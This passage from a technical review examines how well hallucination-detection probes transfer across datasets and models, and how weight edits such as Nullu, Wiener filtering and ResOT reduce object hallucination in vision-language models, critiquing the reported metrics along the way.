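Each answer appears twice, with opposite labels. A score based only on the answer's length, the answer's style or the question's difficulty is the same for both versions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The added word alone doesn't predict the label either, because with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, half of the examples ending in "True" are matches.

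A probe can still use length by combining it with the added word. Suppose 80% of short answers are correct and 80% of long ones are wrong. The rule "predict a match if the answer is short and the word is True, or if the answer is long and the word is False" is then right 80% of the time. A linear probe given length and the added word as two separate numbers can't express this rule, but a non-linear probe can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their non-linear probes may be doing something similar.

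They tested the scheme on three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 20,000 TriviaQA questions up to 32 ways, and they labelled the answers by string matching. They trained small neural networks on the labelled answers and tested them, without refitting, on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. They used only HaluEval's questions, so the wording of its ChatGPT-written hallucinations could not affect the results. For comparison, they trained similar networks with ordinary correct-or-wrong labels at the last token of the answer. The table gives AUROCs with four-class labels first and ordinary labels second.

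| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

Four-class labels did better than ordinary labels in five of the six transfer tests, but for Gemma and Llama they did worse on TriviaQA itself. Bhandari and colleagues take this as support for the idea that ordinary labels let a probe learn shortcuts that work only on the training dataset.

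The token position is an equally plausible cause. The four-class probes read the hidden state at the added word, while the ordinary ones read it at the end of the answer. A model that has just read "True" after an answer may evaluate the answer at that point, much as it does after a PRISM question. Bhandari and colleagues note that training a probe with ordinary labels at the added word would distinguish between the two explanations.

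The AUROCs also measure slightly different things. The four-class AUROCs measure how well a probe recognises matches, but a user wants to know which answers are wrong. To find out, one could score each answer with both "True" and "False" and subtract the second score from the first. The resulting AUROC might be higher or lower than those in the table.

The method uses many labels, with 643,000 training pairs for Gemma and 1.22 million for each of the other models. An automatic labeller makes this practical when reference answers exist, but it was less suitable for PopQA. Llama asked for clarification on 22% of PopQA questions, often because a name was ambiguous, and string matching counted these requests as wrong answers. The probes also depend on the added word. When Bhandari and colleagues applied them at the end of the answer without it, the Gemma probe still reached 0.70 on TriviaQA,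 but the Llama and Qwen probes did no better than chance.

*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) also trains its probe on TriviaQA alone, adding perturbed examples and a constraint meant to make the probe more stable. On PopQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the probe scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on those datasets. The paper emphasises gains of 20 to 30 points over methods based on output probabilities, but an ordinary probe might have beaten those methods too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

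### Linear or non-linear probes

Bhandari and colleagues' neural networks beat the best linear probe on TriviaQA by 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC. This seems to contradict the results of Lee and colleagues, whose neural network and penalised logistic regression differed by at most 0.002. Cho and colleagues also found little benefit from non-linear classifiers.

This is not because the covariance matrix was poorly estimated. Bhandari and colleagues had 280 to 600 training examples per hidden-state dimension, and adding shrinkage to LDA changed its AUROC by at most 0.01.

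The studies used different texts and, more importantly, different labels. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the models read supplied answers, and the probe only had to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. Under the four-class scheme, the probe has to detect whether "True" or "False" matches the answer's correctness, which can be a non-linear problem even if correctness is perfectly linear. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 1 after "True" and −1 after "False". The matches are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the mismatches are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and every linear direction has an AUROC of 0.5. Multiplying the two numbers separates the classes perfectly.

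Real linear probes did better than this, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA, so the models' hidden states must already represent some of the agreement. But the example shows why the non-linear probes' advantage here is weak evidence that correctness is represented non-linearly. A fairer test would compare linear and non-linear probes on the same model-written answers with ordinary labels.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It trained linear and non-linear probes on long texts with each named entity labelled, for example, as "supported" or "unsupported", and the non-linear probes did better. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since their own probes gave one score to a whole answer. One possible explanation is that long texts mix several kinds of error. If wrong dates and wrong names have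 different directions, as the citation experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests, a non-linear probe can use a different direction for each, while a linear probe has to use a single direction for both.

Non-linear probes also don't always transfer better. They did best in five of the six tests by Bhandari and colleagues, but for Qwen on PopQA, the difference of means scored 0.67 and the neural network 0.57. On the TriviaQA validation set, the difference of means had been the weakest method for Qwen, at 0.54, so someone choosing a probe by its TriviaQA results would have picked the wrong one for PopQA.

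Bhandari and colleagues found a similar problem when they reduced Gemma's hidden states with SVD before training. With 32 directions, the AUROC was still 0.71 on both TriviaQA and HaluEval, but it fell to 0.54 on PopQA. Keeping 256 directions preserved all the transfer to PopQA. Five PLS directions succeeded in the tests by Cho and colleagues, which is consistent with this result because PLS, unlike SVD, uses the labels. Still, the drop on PopQA is a reason to test a reduced probe on more than one new dataset.

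### Refitting on the target task

Someone who can label answers from the new task can fit a new direction, but this is adaptation rather than transfer. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) defines the transfer problem as training on one domain and detecting hallucinations in several others, so using labels from those other domains changes the problem. A high AUROC after refitting shows that the new task's hidden states contain a usable pattern, but not that the old direction captured it.

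Refitting makes sense when a detector has one stable use, such as checking answers about a company's insurance policies. The examples then need labelling only once, and the calibration set can match what users will ask. Refitting works less well for a general assistant, because nobody can label a sample of every task in advance. Dubanowska and colleagues likewise recommend restricting a detector to a narrower kind of hallucination instead of building a general one.

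Training data from another dataset may not help much once some target examples are labelled. Lee and colleagues adapted probes for Mistral-7B from one dataset to another using 500 labelled target examples. The average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target dataset. They describe this as rapid recovery, but a probe fitted only to the 500 target examples might have done better. On TruthfulQA, their adapted probes reached 0.69 and 0.72. Cho and colleagues fitted new probes to TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B and reached 0.83 with 50 labels and 0.91 with 400. The models and methods differ, but the gap is large enough to justify comparing any adapted probe with a new one fitted to the same target labels.

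With very few labels, we can keep the old direction and refit only how its score s translates into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·s.

This method fits two numbers, a and b, instead of thousands. Changing a corrects a shifted cut-off, and a negative b reverses a direction that ranks answers backwards. For example, the TruthfulQA probe for Llama-3.2-1B had an AUROC of 0.18 on HaluEval, which reversing would turn into 0.82. If b is close to zero, the old direction doesn't help on the new task. Reversal is the only way this method can improve the ranking, so it would still fall short of the 0.99 that a new probe reached on HaluEval.

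That 0.99 also shows a risk of refitting. Even with the original GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the probe scored 0.98 on HaluEval, but only 0.58 on SciQ's science questions. Such a small model probably couldn't answer nearly all of HaluEval's questions correctly. The probe more likely picked up the wording or format of the hallucinated answers, so a refitted direction needs the same checks as the original.

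## Using a probe with a different model

A new dataset changes the text a probe has to judge, while a new model changes the hidden states themselves. Refitting a probe for every model takes labels, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse an existing one. They call three quite different things "cross-model transfer":

| | What carries over | Whose hidden states are scored | What the new model supplies |
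|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The whole probe | The original model's, while it reads the new model's text | Its text |
| Mapping | The probe, through a learned conversion | The new model's, converted to resemble the original's | Hidden states for text that both models have read |
| Inheritance | Which parts of the model are informative | The new model's | A shared ancestor |

None of these applies a probe's weights directly to another model's hidden states. That is often impossible because the hidden states differ in length, and it tends to fail even when the lengths match. Suppose one model represents a correct answer as (0, 0) and a hallucinated one as (2, 0), while another uses (0, 0) and (0, 2). The direction (1, 0) separates the answers in the first model but gives both a score of 0 in the second. Both models hold the same information, but in different positions, because nothing in training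 makes the positions match.

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on one model's raw hidden states and tested them on another's. Across five pairs of models, the AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Mismatched positions in the hidden states would be enough to cause this, so it doesn't show that the models represent hallucination differently. For each of 5,000 questions, they also found the ten most similar examples in each model. Between 3% and 11% of these were the same in both models, compared with 0.2% expected by chance, so the models partly matched in which answers they represented as similar.

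They then gave the detector features based on how an answer's tokens relate to one another, which should depend less on a particular model. This raised the AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67. Perplexity, which needs no training, reached about 0.63.

### Reading another model's text

The simplest way to reuse a probe is to keep it on its original model and run that model on another model's answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, using long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels.

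Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models (two Llama models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B) on that model's own answers. They then tested each model's probe on the other models' answers, and AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. The training text was also partly interchangeable. A Mistral probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers had an AUROC within 0.02 of one trained on Mistral's own, so one expensive set of labels can serve several models.

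These probes used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small additions to a model's weights, so the hidden states changed along with the probe. On Llama-3.1-8B's long answers, the LoRA probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.854 for a linear probe. The cross-model tests used only LoRA probes, so they don't show how well a direction in the unmodified model's hidden states would have done.

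*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe. A reading model, called the observer, receives a source text followed by a continuation. A logistic regression uses the observer's hidden state at the last token to predict whether the source supports the final sentence. For two sets of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a GPT-4.1 model wrote both the supported sentences and the unsupported ones, which added an invented detail.

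With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the F1 score was 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum. A probe fitted to one dataset scored almost as well on the other. The F1 score of a detector based on the number of word sequences shared by the summary and the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42 when it was moved from CNN/DailyMail to XSum. This is good evidence that the probe transfers between news sources, but the invented details came from nearly the same prompt and model in both datasets.

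O'Neill and colleagues also wrote ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories whose endings may contradict an earlier fact, such as a bald man going for a haircut. On these stories, the probes' F1 was only 0.75 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter version. If the classes are balanced, flagging every story gives an F1 of 0.67. The probes were also trained on other ContraTales stories, so these figures don't measure transfer from news to logical contradictions.

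Training the observer further on 1,000 correct stories raised Gemma-2-9B's F1 to 0.89. O'Neill and colleagues describe this as adaptation without new hallucination labels, although someone still has to know that the stories are correct. If the 1,000 stories included correct endings from the test set, F1 may have risen simply because the observer had already been trained on those endings.

Each of these datasets had continuations from only one or two closely related models. *Grounding Probes* better tests whether one probe works on text from many models, because it uses the RAGTruth responses, which come from six. It fitted probes to 15,090 labelled responses and tested them on 2,700 others. The AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, 0.884 with the 7B version, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B.

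The table shows the largest observer's results for each writer. For comparison, it also includes LettuceDetect-large, a much smaller model trained to mark unsupported passages.

| Writer | Responses with hallucinations | LettuceDetect-large | Observer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 |
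| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 |
| All responses together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 |

The probe's scores for the six writers average 0.857, so its overall score of 0.894 partly reflects its ability to tell unreliable writers from reliable ones. Its scores for RAGTruth's three tasks average 0.859, so recognising the task explains much less here than in the pooled results of Dubanowska and colleagues.

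The training data included text from all six writer models. To estimate performance on a new writer, *Grounding Probes* refitted the probe without one writer and without any of the source texts used for testing. The AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, with changes ranging from −0.018 to +0.013 across writers. This is encouraging, but all six models date from 2023, and a recent model may make different mistakes. Without refitting, the AUROC on HaluEval depended heavily on the task. It was 0.837 to 0.943 for questions, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.

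These results are far better than the 0.46 that *PARALLAX* reported for a linear probe on RAGTruth. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. *Grounding Probes* used thousands of labels and averaged the hidden states over the whole response. When it used only the second-last token instead, the AUROC fell by about 0.10 to 0.12, even at the best layer for that token.

The observers' hidden states were also more informative than their stated judgements. When asked whether any part of a response was unsupported, the same four models had AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The test used only one prompt, and Llama's below-chance result suggests that this prompt worked poorly for some models. A better prompt might narrow the gap.

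A probe can check responses from closed models such as GPT-4 by using the hidden states of a second model, the observer, as it processes the text. The observer has to run on every response, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds on one A100 processor. Switching to a different observer requires fitting the probe again.

### What a reader can detect

When one model reads another model's answer, the reader's hidden states depend only on the text and the reader's own weights. Suppose two models answer the same question with the same sentence, giving a scientist's birth year as 1931, but one is certain of the year and the other is guessing. A third model that reads the two answers will have identical hidden states for both, so a probe on those states will give them the same score. The probe can detect a writer's uncertainty only if it affects the wording.

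A model reading another model's text can still detect an unusually obscure name, a date that conflicts with what it has learned, or a detail missing from the supplied document. The small losses Obeso and colleagues measured suggest that probes on a model's own answers also rely largely on such features. The labelling encourages this, because an entity too obscure to verify was labelled hallucinated even if it was real.

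Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better on every model's text. This implies that a large model's probe can judge a smaller model's answers better than the smaller model's own probe can. It also suggests that private uncertainty isn't the main signal, since that should give the advantage to the probe on the model that wrote the text. However, larger models also had more trainable LoRA weights, which may explain some of their lead. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it contained correct facts that smaller models hadn't learned.

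A hallucination detector can reasonably use a probe on one model (the reader) to check text written by another (the writer), because a sentence is equally true or false whoever wrote it. But the probe's success is no evidence that the writer "knew" it was making something up, nor does it rule out a signal found only in the writer's hidden states. Models trained on similar data are often unsure about the same facts, so the reader's uncertainty can stand in for the writer's. To measure what the writer's hidden states add, we could score its answers with a probe on each model and check whether the writer's score improves a logistic regression that already includes the reader's.

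*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports that a small model can detect hallucinations in a larger model's text as well as the larger model can. The task was to find the exact token where a hallucination begins, scored by average precision, which is the share of flagged tokens that are right, averaged over cut-offs from strict to lenient. On text by Mistral-7B, a detector using SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) scored 0.242, compared with 0.221 for a detector using Mistral's own hidden states and 0.005 for chance.

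But the test set contained only 57 such tokens, and the result comes from one training run. With two simpler detectors, Mistral did slightly better on its own text. The experiment shows that a smaller model reading the text can be competitive, but not that other models generally detect hallucinations better than the model that wrote the text.

The probe used by O'Neill and colleagues may partly measure how new the content of a text is. When they applied it to a million passages of unrelated text, the passages with the lowest scores, which should indicate faithful text, were consistently repetitive. Repetition and faithfulness can overlap because a sentence that sticks to an article repeats much of it, while an invented detail is new.

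Steering gave a similar result. Adding the direction to Gemma-2-2B while it summarised news raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86% and kept repetition below 5%. When the direction was subtracted, 35% of summaries had hallucinations, but 84% were repetitive. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but repetitive summaries are not much of an improvement. Scoring new, correct details and repeated, false ones would be a useful check.

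### Mapping one model's hidden states onto another's

A learned map tries to solve the problem of mismatched positions directly. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, developed one called OmniProbe for six vision-language models. The models have hidden states of different lengths and split words into tokens differently. OmniProbe works as follows:

1. Choose a source model and reduce its hidden states to 256 numbers with SVD. Train a probe on responses in which every hallucinated word is labelled.
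2. Have the source and target models read the same responses. For each word, average the hidden states of its tokens in each model. This gives a pair of lists, xᵢ from the target and zᵢ from the source, even when the models split the word differently.
3. Use ridge regression on 90% of the responses to predict the source's numbers from the target's. Use the other 10% to choose the strength of the penalty.
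4. For a new response, convert the target's hidden states with this map and apply the source's probe and cut-off unchanged.

Ridge regression finds the matrix M and the constants c that minimise

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − (Mxᵢ + c)‖² + λ‖M‖².

The left-hand term measures how badly the map reproduces the source's hidden states. The right-hand term is an L2 penalty. Neither term contains a hallucination label. If the source probe were a single direction w, its score would be

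w·(Mx + c) = (Mᵀw)·x + w·c,

so Mᵀw would be the corresponding direction in the target model. The actual probe is a small recurrent network that reads the words in both directions, so it has no such single direction.

Shi and colleagues tested transfer between all 30 ordered pairs of the six models. On HalLoc-Instruct, from the HalLoc dataset, the average F1 was 84.92%. However, all six models were given the same answers in this test, with the same words labelled as hallucinated. A map that preserved little more than each word's identity could therefore transfer anything the source probe had learned about which words are likely to be hallucinated.

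The *HalluWord* benchmark is harder because it uses each model's own responses to 1,500 questions about images. Two AI annotators labelled the words, and people reviewed their disagreements. The average F1 over the five targets ranged from 49% to 54%, depending on the source.

Only part of this drop comes from the map. F1 also tends to be lower when hallucinated words are rare, and they make up only 6% to 10% of the words in most of these models' responses. A better comparison is with a similar probe trained on the target model's own labels. The table gives this comparison for the source model LLaVA-1.5-7B and four target models.

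| Target model | AUROC, own labels | AUROC, mapped | Average precision, own labels | Average precision, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| InternVL2-4B | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.567 | 0.561 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.462 | 0.360 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.542 | 0.465 |

The mapped probe did almost as well as the target's own probe on two targets. On the other two, its AUROC was still close, but its average precision was 0.08 to 0.10 lower. Hallucinated words are so rare that a small increase in the share of correct words with high scores barely affects the AUROC but causes many more false alarms. Judging from the reported accuracy and recall, mapping lowered F1 by about 6 points on average across these four models.

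A more complicated, non-linear map did no better than ridge regression. TruthPrInt's shared-subspace method requires hidden states of equal length, so Shi and colleagues could use it on only one target, where it scored 0.516. Raising the number of dimensions from 256 to 512, to keep more detail from the source, improved LLaVA's F1 on its own responses from 67.7% to 68.3% but lowered the average on the targets from 49.1% to 47.0%.

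Fitting the map requires no labels for the target model, but it does require running both models on the same images and responses, matching their words and recording both sets of hidden states. Training the source probe still requires word-level labels, and *HalluWord* supplies nearly 14,000 labelled training responses from LLaVA.

Shi and colleagues measured how many paired responses are enough on HalLoc-Instruct. With LLaVA as the source, 100 responses gave an average F1 of 78.5%, 1,000 gave 83.3%, 5,000 gave 84.8%, and all 80,667 gave only 85.2%. These responses came from the same dataset as the test data, so a map fitted to one kind of image or question may need new pairs for another.

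A more direct alternative is to run the source model on the target model's response. This gives the exact hidden states that the map estimates, so mapping makes sense mainly when running a second model on every response takes too much compute.

When it isn't, a strong model that reads the responses can do much better. Shi and colleagues trained OmniDetect, a 27-billion-parameter model, to mark hallucinated words in other models' responses. On Qwen3.5-4B, whose responses weren't used to train it, OmniDetect reached an F1 of 64.5%, compared with 47.8% for OmniProbe using LLaVA. The difference also reflects OmniDetect's larger size and its training on labelled responses from five models.

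### Heads inherited within a model family

Developers often build a vision-language model by adding an image component to an existing language model and training it further. The new model keeps the language model's layers and attention heads, so a given head may have the same role in both.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tested this by fitting a linear probe to each head's output at the last token of an answer. Each probe classified whether an answer agreed with the supplied text or image, and its cross-validated accuracy was the head's "Truth Score". They then correlated the scores of corresponding heads in different models.

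The vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT are built on Vicuna-7B, and two others are built on Qwen2.5. When a base model and a model built on it were probed with the same or closely matched data, the correlations were about 0.77 to 0.98. Some of these tests gave the vision-language model only text or a black image, which makes a high correlation less surprising. The correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64 when the datasets differed, with text for Vicuna and images for the models built on it. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08.

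The likely reason is that further training changed the heads very little. The average difference in attention weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Choi and colleagues add that truthful heads tend to be in the middle and later layers, which change least. The evidence that truthful heads are concentrated there is weak. In LLaVA-1.5, 80% of the top 20 heads are in layers 10 to 31, but those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so we would expect about 69% by chance.

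The low correlation with Mistral also doesn't show that unrelated models lack similar heads, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 5 in Vicuna may serve the same function as head 12 in Mistral, and a comparison by position would miss the similarity. Matching heads by their behaviour would be a fairer test.

Choi and colleagues used the ancestor's scores to strengthen high-scoring heads in its descendants and weaken low-scoring ones, with mixed results. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in an image, accuracy on one set of images rose by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points for three models and fell by 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5. On 500 image captions, the share containing a hallucinated object fell from 23.0% to 17.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and by 0.6 to 2.2 points for the other three models. The smaller drops could be sampling error.

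They also tried this on text, using scores from LLaMA2-7B, the model Vicuna was derived from. Vicuna's accuracy at recognising hallucinated answers in HaluEval rose from 38.9% to 48.5%, a large gain but still no better than guessing, which would give about 50%.

A Truth Score measures how well a head separates the two kinds of answer, but it doesn't identify the direction that separates them. Two heads can have the same score even if their directions are perpendicular. Because the weights change only slightly from ancestor to descendant, it is plausible that the direction is also similar in both models. Applying the ancestor's probe unchanged to the descendant's head would test this. Until that test is done, the ancestor's scores are best used to choose which heads to fit a new probe on.

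## Finding hallucination directions in vision-language models

*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image usually enters a language model. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, converts the image into a list of vectors. A projection layer then gives these vectors the same length as the language model's hidden states. LLaVA-1.5 places them before the text, while MiniGPT-4 first compresses them into a smaller set. The hidden state of a word in a caption can therefore reflect the image as well as the earlier text.

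For vision-language models, a calibration pair is one image with two captions, one faithful and one hallucinated. The model processes the image with each caption, and subtracting the resulting hidden states largely cancels the image's contribution, just as a question's topic cancels between paired answers. Ali and colleagues average the hidden states over all of a caption's tokens, while *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token's hidden state.

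Both studies take their caption pairs from the LURE dataset, but their accounts of who wrote the captions differ. Ali and colleagues describe the hallucinated captions as the model's own. Zhao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 wrote them and that the faithful captions come from LLaVA-Instruct-150K. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the captions in each pair differ in origin as well as truth. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on data from LLaVA-Instruct, so a direction found in that model could partly measure how familiar a caption is.

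Software can also label single object words. It checks each object named in a caption against human annotations of the image and labels the word real or hallucinated. One caption then supplies several examples by the same writer about the same image. Labelling single words also avoids averaging over all of a caption's tokens, which dilutes the signal. If two of a caption's 100 tokens name absent objects and only their hidden states shift, the average shifts by just 2% as much.

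### CHAIR and POPE

CHAIR scores captions that a model writes freely, usually for photographs from the COCO collection. CHAIR_S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR_I is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. If one caption mentions four objects, including one that is absent from the image, and another mentions six that are all present, CHAIR_S is 50% and CHAIR_I is 10%.

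CHAIR matches words literally, which causes mistakes such as treating the colour orange as a fruit or counting the dog in "no dog". Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, found that such mistakes made up 127 of the 440 hallucinations CHAIR counted for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 9 of 431 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Captions that name fewer objects also tend to score better, however accurate the model is.

POPE consists of 9,000 yes-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about 500 COCO images. The questions are in three equal parts that differ in how the absent objects are chosen. They are chosen at random in the first part, from common objects in the second, and from objects that often appear alongside those in the image in the third, called adversarial. POPE tests recognition, so a good score doesn't guarantee accurate captions. A model may answer "no" when asked about an object but still mention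 it when describing the image.

### Removing the largest differences

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, edit a model's weights to suppress directions associated with hallucination. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. For each pair i, subtract the hidden state of the faithful caption from that of the hallucinated one, which gives a difference dᵢ.
2. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D and compute its SVD. Put the k directions with the largest singular values into the columns of a matrix V.
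3. Replace the layer's output weights W with (I − VVᵀ)W.

For a single direction, this is the removal formula described earlier, which Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) derive in *Supplementary materials for Nullu*. Here it edits the weights, so it changes only what the edited layers add to the hidden state and doesn't remove anything earlier layers may have added along the direction.

The SVD finds the main directions of DᵀD/N, which equals the covariance of the differences plus μμᵀ, where μ is the difference of means. If all pairs differed by the same vector, the top direction would be the difference of means. If the captions also vary in length or style, the top directions can reflect that variation instead. Yang and colleagues report that the directions contain the language model's prior expectations, which might include a fork beside a plate whether or not the photograph shows one.

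The results depend heavily on caption length. With LLaVA-1.5 and captions of at most 64 tokens, Ali and colleagues measured a CHAIR_S of 19.0% for Nullu and 18.9% for the unedited model. With a limit of 512 tokens, Zhao and colleagues found a drop from 51.4% to 39.4%. Longer captions contain more errors for an edit to prevent. Wang and Lai found that the share of hallucinated object mentions rose from 3–8% in the first third of a caption to 21–41% in the last, depending on the model.

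### Shrinking directions instead of removing them

Ali and colleagues use the same kind of differences but weaken each direction by a different amount. They treat a hidden state as a truthful part plus a hallucination part, and find the main directions of the matrix DᵀD/N. Along direction j, let τⱼ² be the variance of the truthful hidden states and λⱼ the average squared difference between the two captions' hidden states, which they treat as the hallucination variance. The direction's gain, the factor that multiplies it, is

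γⱼ = τⱼ² / (τⱼ² + λⱼ).

With a truthful variance of 4 and a hallucination variance of 1, the gain is 4/5 = 0.8. This is a Wiener filter, a standard tool for removing noise from a signal. If the two parts average zero and are uncorrelated, this gain minimizes the expected squared error in recovering the truthful part.

Ali and colleagues then raise the gain to a power α, the sharpness exponent. With α = 10, the gain of 0.8 becomes 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so the edit removes almost nine tenths of what the layer adds along that direction. They used an exponent of 10 for MiniGPT-4, 20 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 60 for LLaVA-1.5. At 60, the edit removes more than half of what the layer adds along a direction whose hallucination variance is only 1.2% of its truthful variance. With these exponents, the edit is much closer to Nullu's complete removal than it would be with the basic formula.

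The exponent also departs from the theory. In the example, the expected squared error is 1 with the hidden state unchanged and 0.8 with a gain of 0.8. A gain of 0.11 raises it to 0.89² × 4 + 0.11² × 1 ≈ 3.2, because it also removes most of the truthful part. If such a strong filter reduces hallucinations, better recovery of the truthful state is unlikely to be the whole reason.

The calibration set had about 3,000 LURE pairs per model. Another 100 COCO images with annotated objects were used to choose the exponent and layers. The table gives CHAIR_S for captions of at most 64 tokens, all generated with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once.

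| Model | Unedited | Nullu | Wiener filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.4% | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 21.5% | 19.1% | 16.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 19.6% | 17.1% | 15.4% |

The filter did best on all three models, but its results varied between runs by about 2 to 3 points, which is as large as its lead over Nullu. On POPE's adversarial questions, it raised mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy from 68.3% to 69.7% without beam search.

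Part of the improvement on CHAIR comes from naming fewer objects. With the newer model Gemma3-4B, the filter lowered CHAIR_S from 35.7% to 26.1%, CHAIR_I from 8.0% to 7.3%, and the average number of objects per caption from 8.21 to 7.11. Ali and colleagues consider the loss of objects small compared with the drop in hallucination. But if CHAIR_I and the object average count the same mentions, hallucinated objects fell from 0.66 to 0.52 per caption and real ones from 7.55 to 6.59, a loss of about seven real objects for every hallucinated one removed.

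To check the pairing, Ali and colleagues shuffled the truthful captions among the images. The variances of the two parts then no longer added up to that of the hallucinated hidden states, and the error rose from 0.10 to 1.41. This shows that the decomposition depends on matched images. Measuring CHAIR with a filter built from the shuffled pairs would have tested whether matched images also matter for hallucinations.

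### Moving hidden states towards faithful ones

Both edits also weaken whatever useful information lies along the chosen directions. Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this with ResOT, which changes selected components of a hidden state to resemble those of faithful captions. It uses 5,000 LURE pairs:

1. Compute separate SVDs of the faithful and hallucinated hidden states, and keep the top r directions of each as the columns of B_F and B_H.
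2. Remove from the hallucinated directions whatever lies in the faithful subspace: B_res = (I − B_F B_Fᵀ)B_H. The k main directions of the result form the columns of U.
3. Reduce every hidden state h to the k scores z = Uᵀh. Estimate the average and covariance of these scores for faithful captions (μ_F, Σ_F) and hallucinated ones (μ_H, Σ_H).
4. While the model writes, move the scores of its current hidden state part of the way to T(z) = μ_F + A(z − μ_H), and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

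The matrix A is

A = Σ_H^(−1/2) (Σ_H^(1/2) Σ_F Σ_H^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_H^(−1/2).

Among all maps of this form that give the hallucinated scores the same average and covariance as the faithful ones, this one moves the scores the least, measured by expected squared distance. With one score, A is the faithful standard deviation divided by the hallucinated one. Suppose the hallucinated scores have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the faithful ones have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then T(z) = 1 + 0.5(z − 3), which moves a score of 5 to 2, while Nullu's kind of removal would set it to 0.

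A gate controls how far each hidden state moves:

h_new = h + αg·U(T(z) − z),

where α is an overall strength between 0 and 1. The gate g is close to 1 if z fits the hallucinated distribution much better than the faithful one, and close to 0 in the opposite case. In the example, a score of 5 has a gate above 0.99. A score of 1, the faithful average, has a gate of 0.23, so at full strength it moves only from 1 to 0.77 instead of all the way to T(1) = 0.

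To choose the number of directions and the strength, Zhao and colleagues fitted on 4,500 pairs and validated on 500, then refitted on all 5,000. These are their results, with captions of up to 512 tokens and POPE accuracy averaged over its three parts:

| Model | CHAIR_S: unedited / Nullu / ResOT | POPE: unedited / Nullu / ResOT |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.4% / 39.4% / 29.2% | 84.2% / 85.5% / 86.1% |
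| mPLUG-Owl2 | 56.8% / 41.2% / 30.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% / 82.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.2% / 44.0% / 39.8% | 84.2% / 84.6% / 86.2% |

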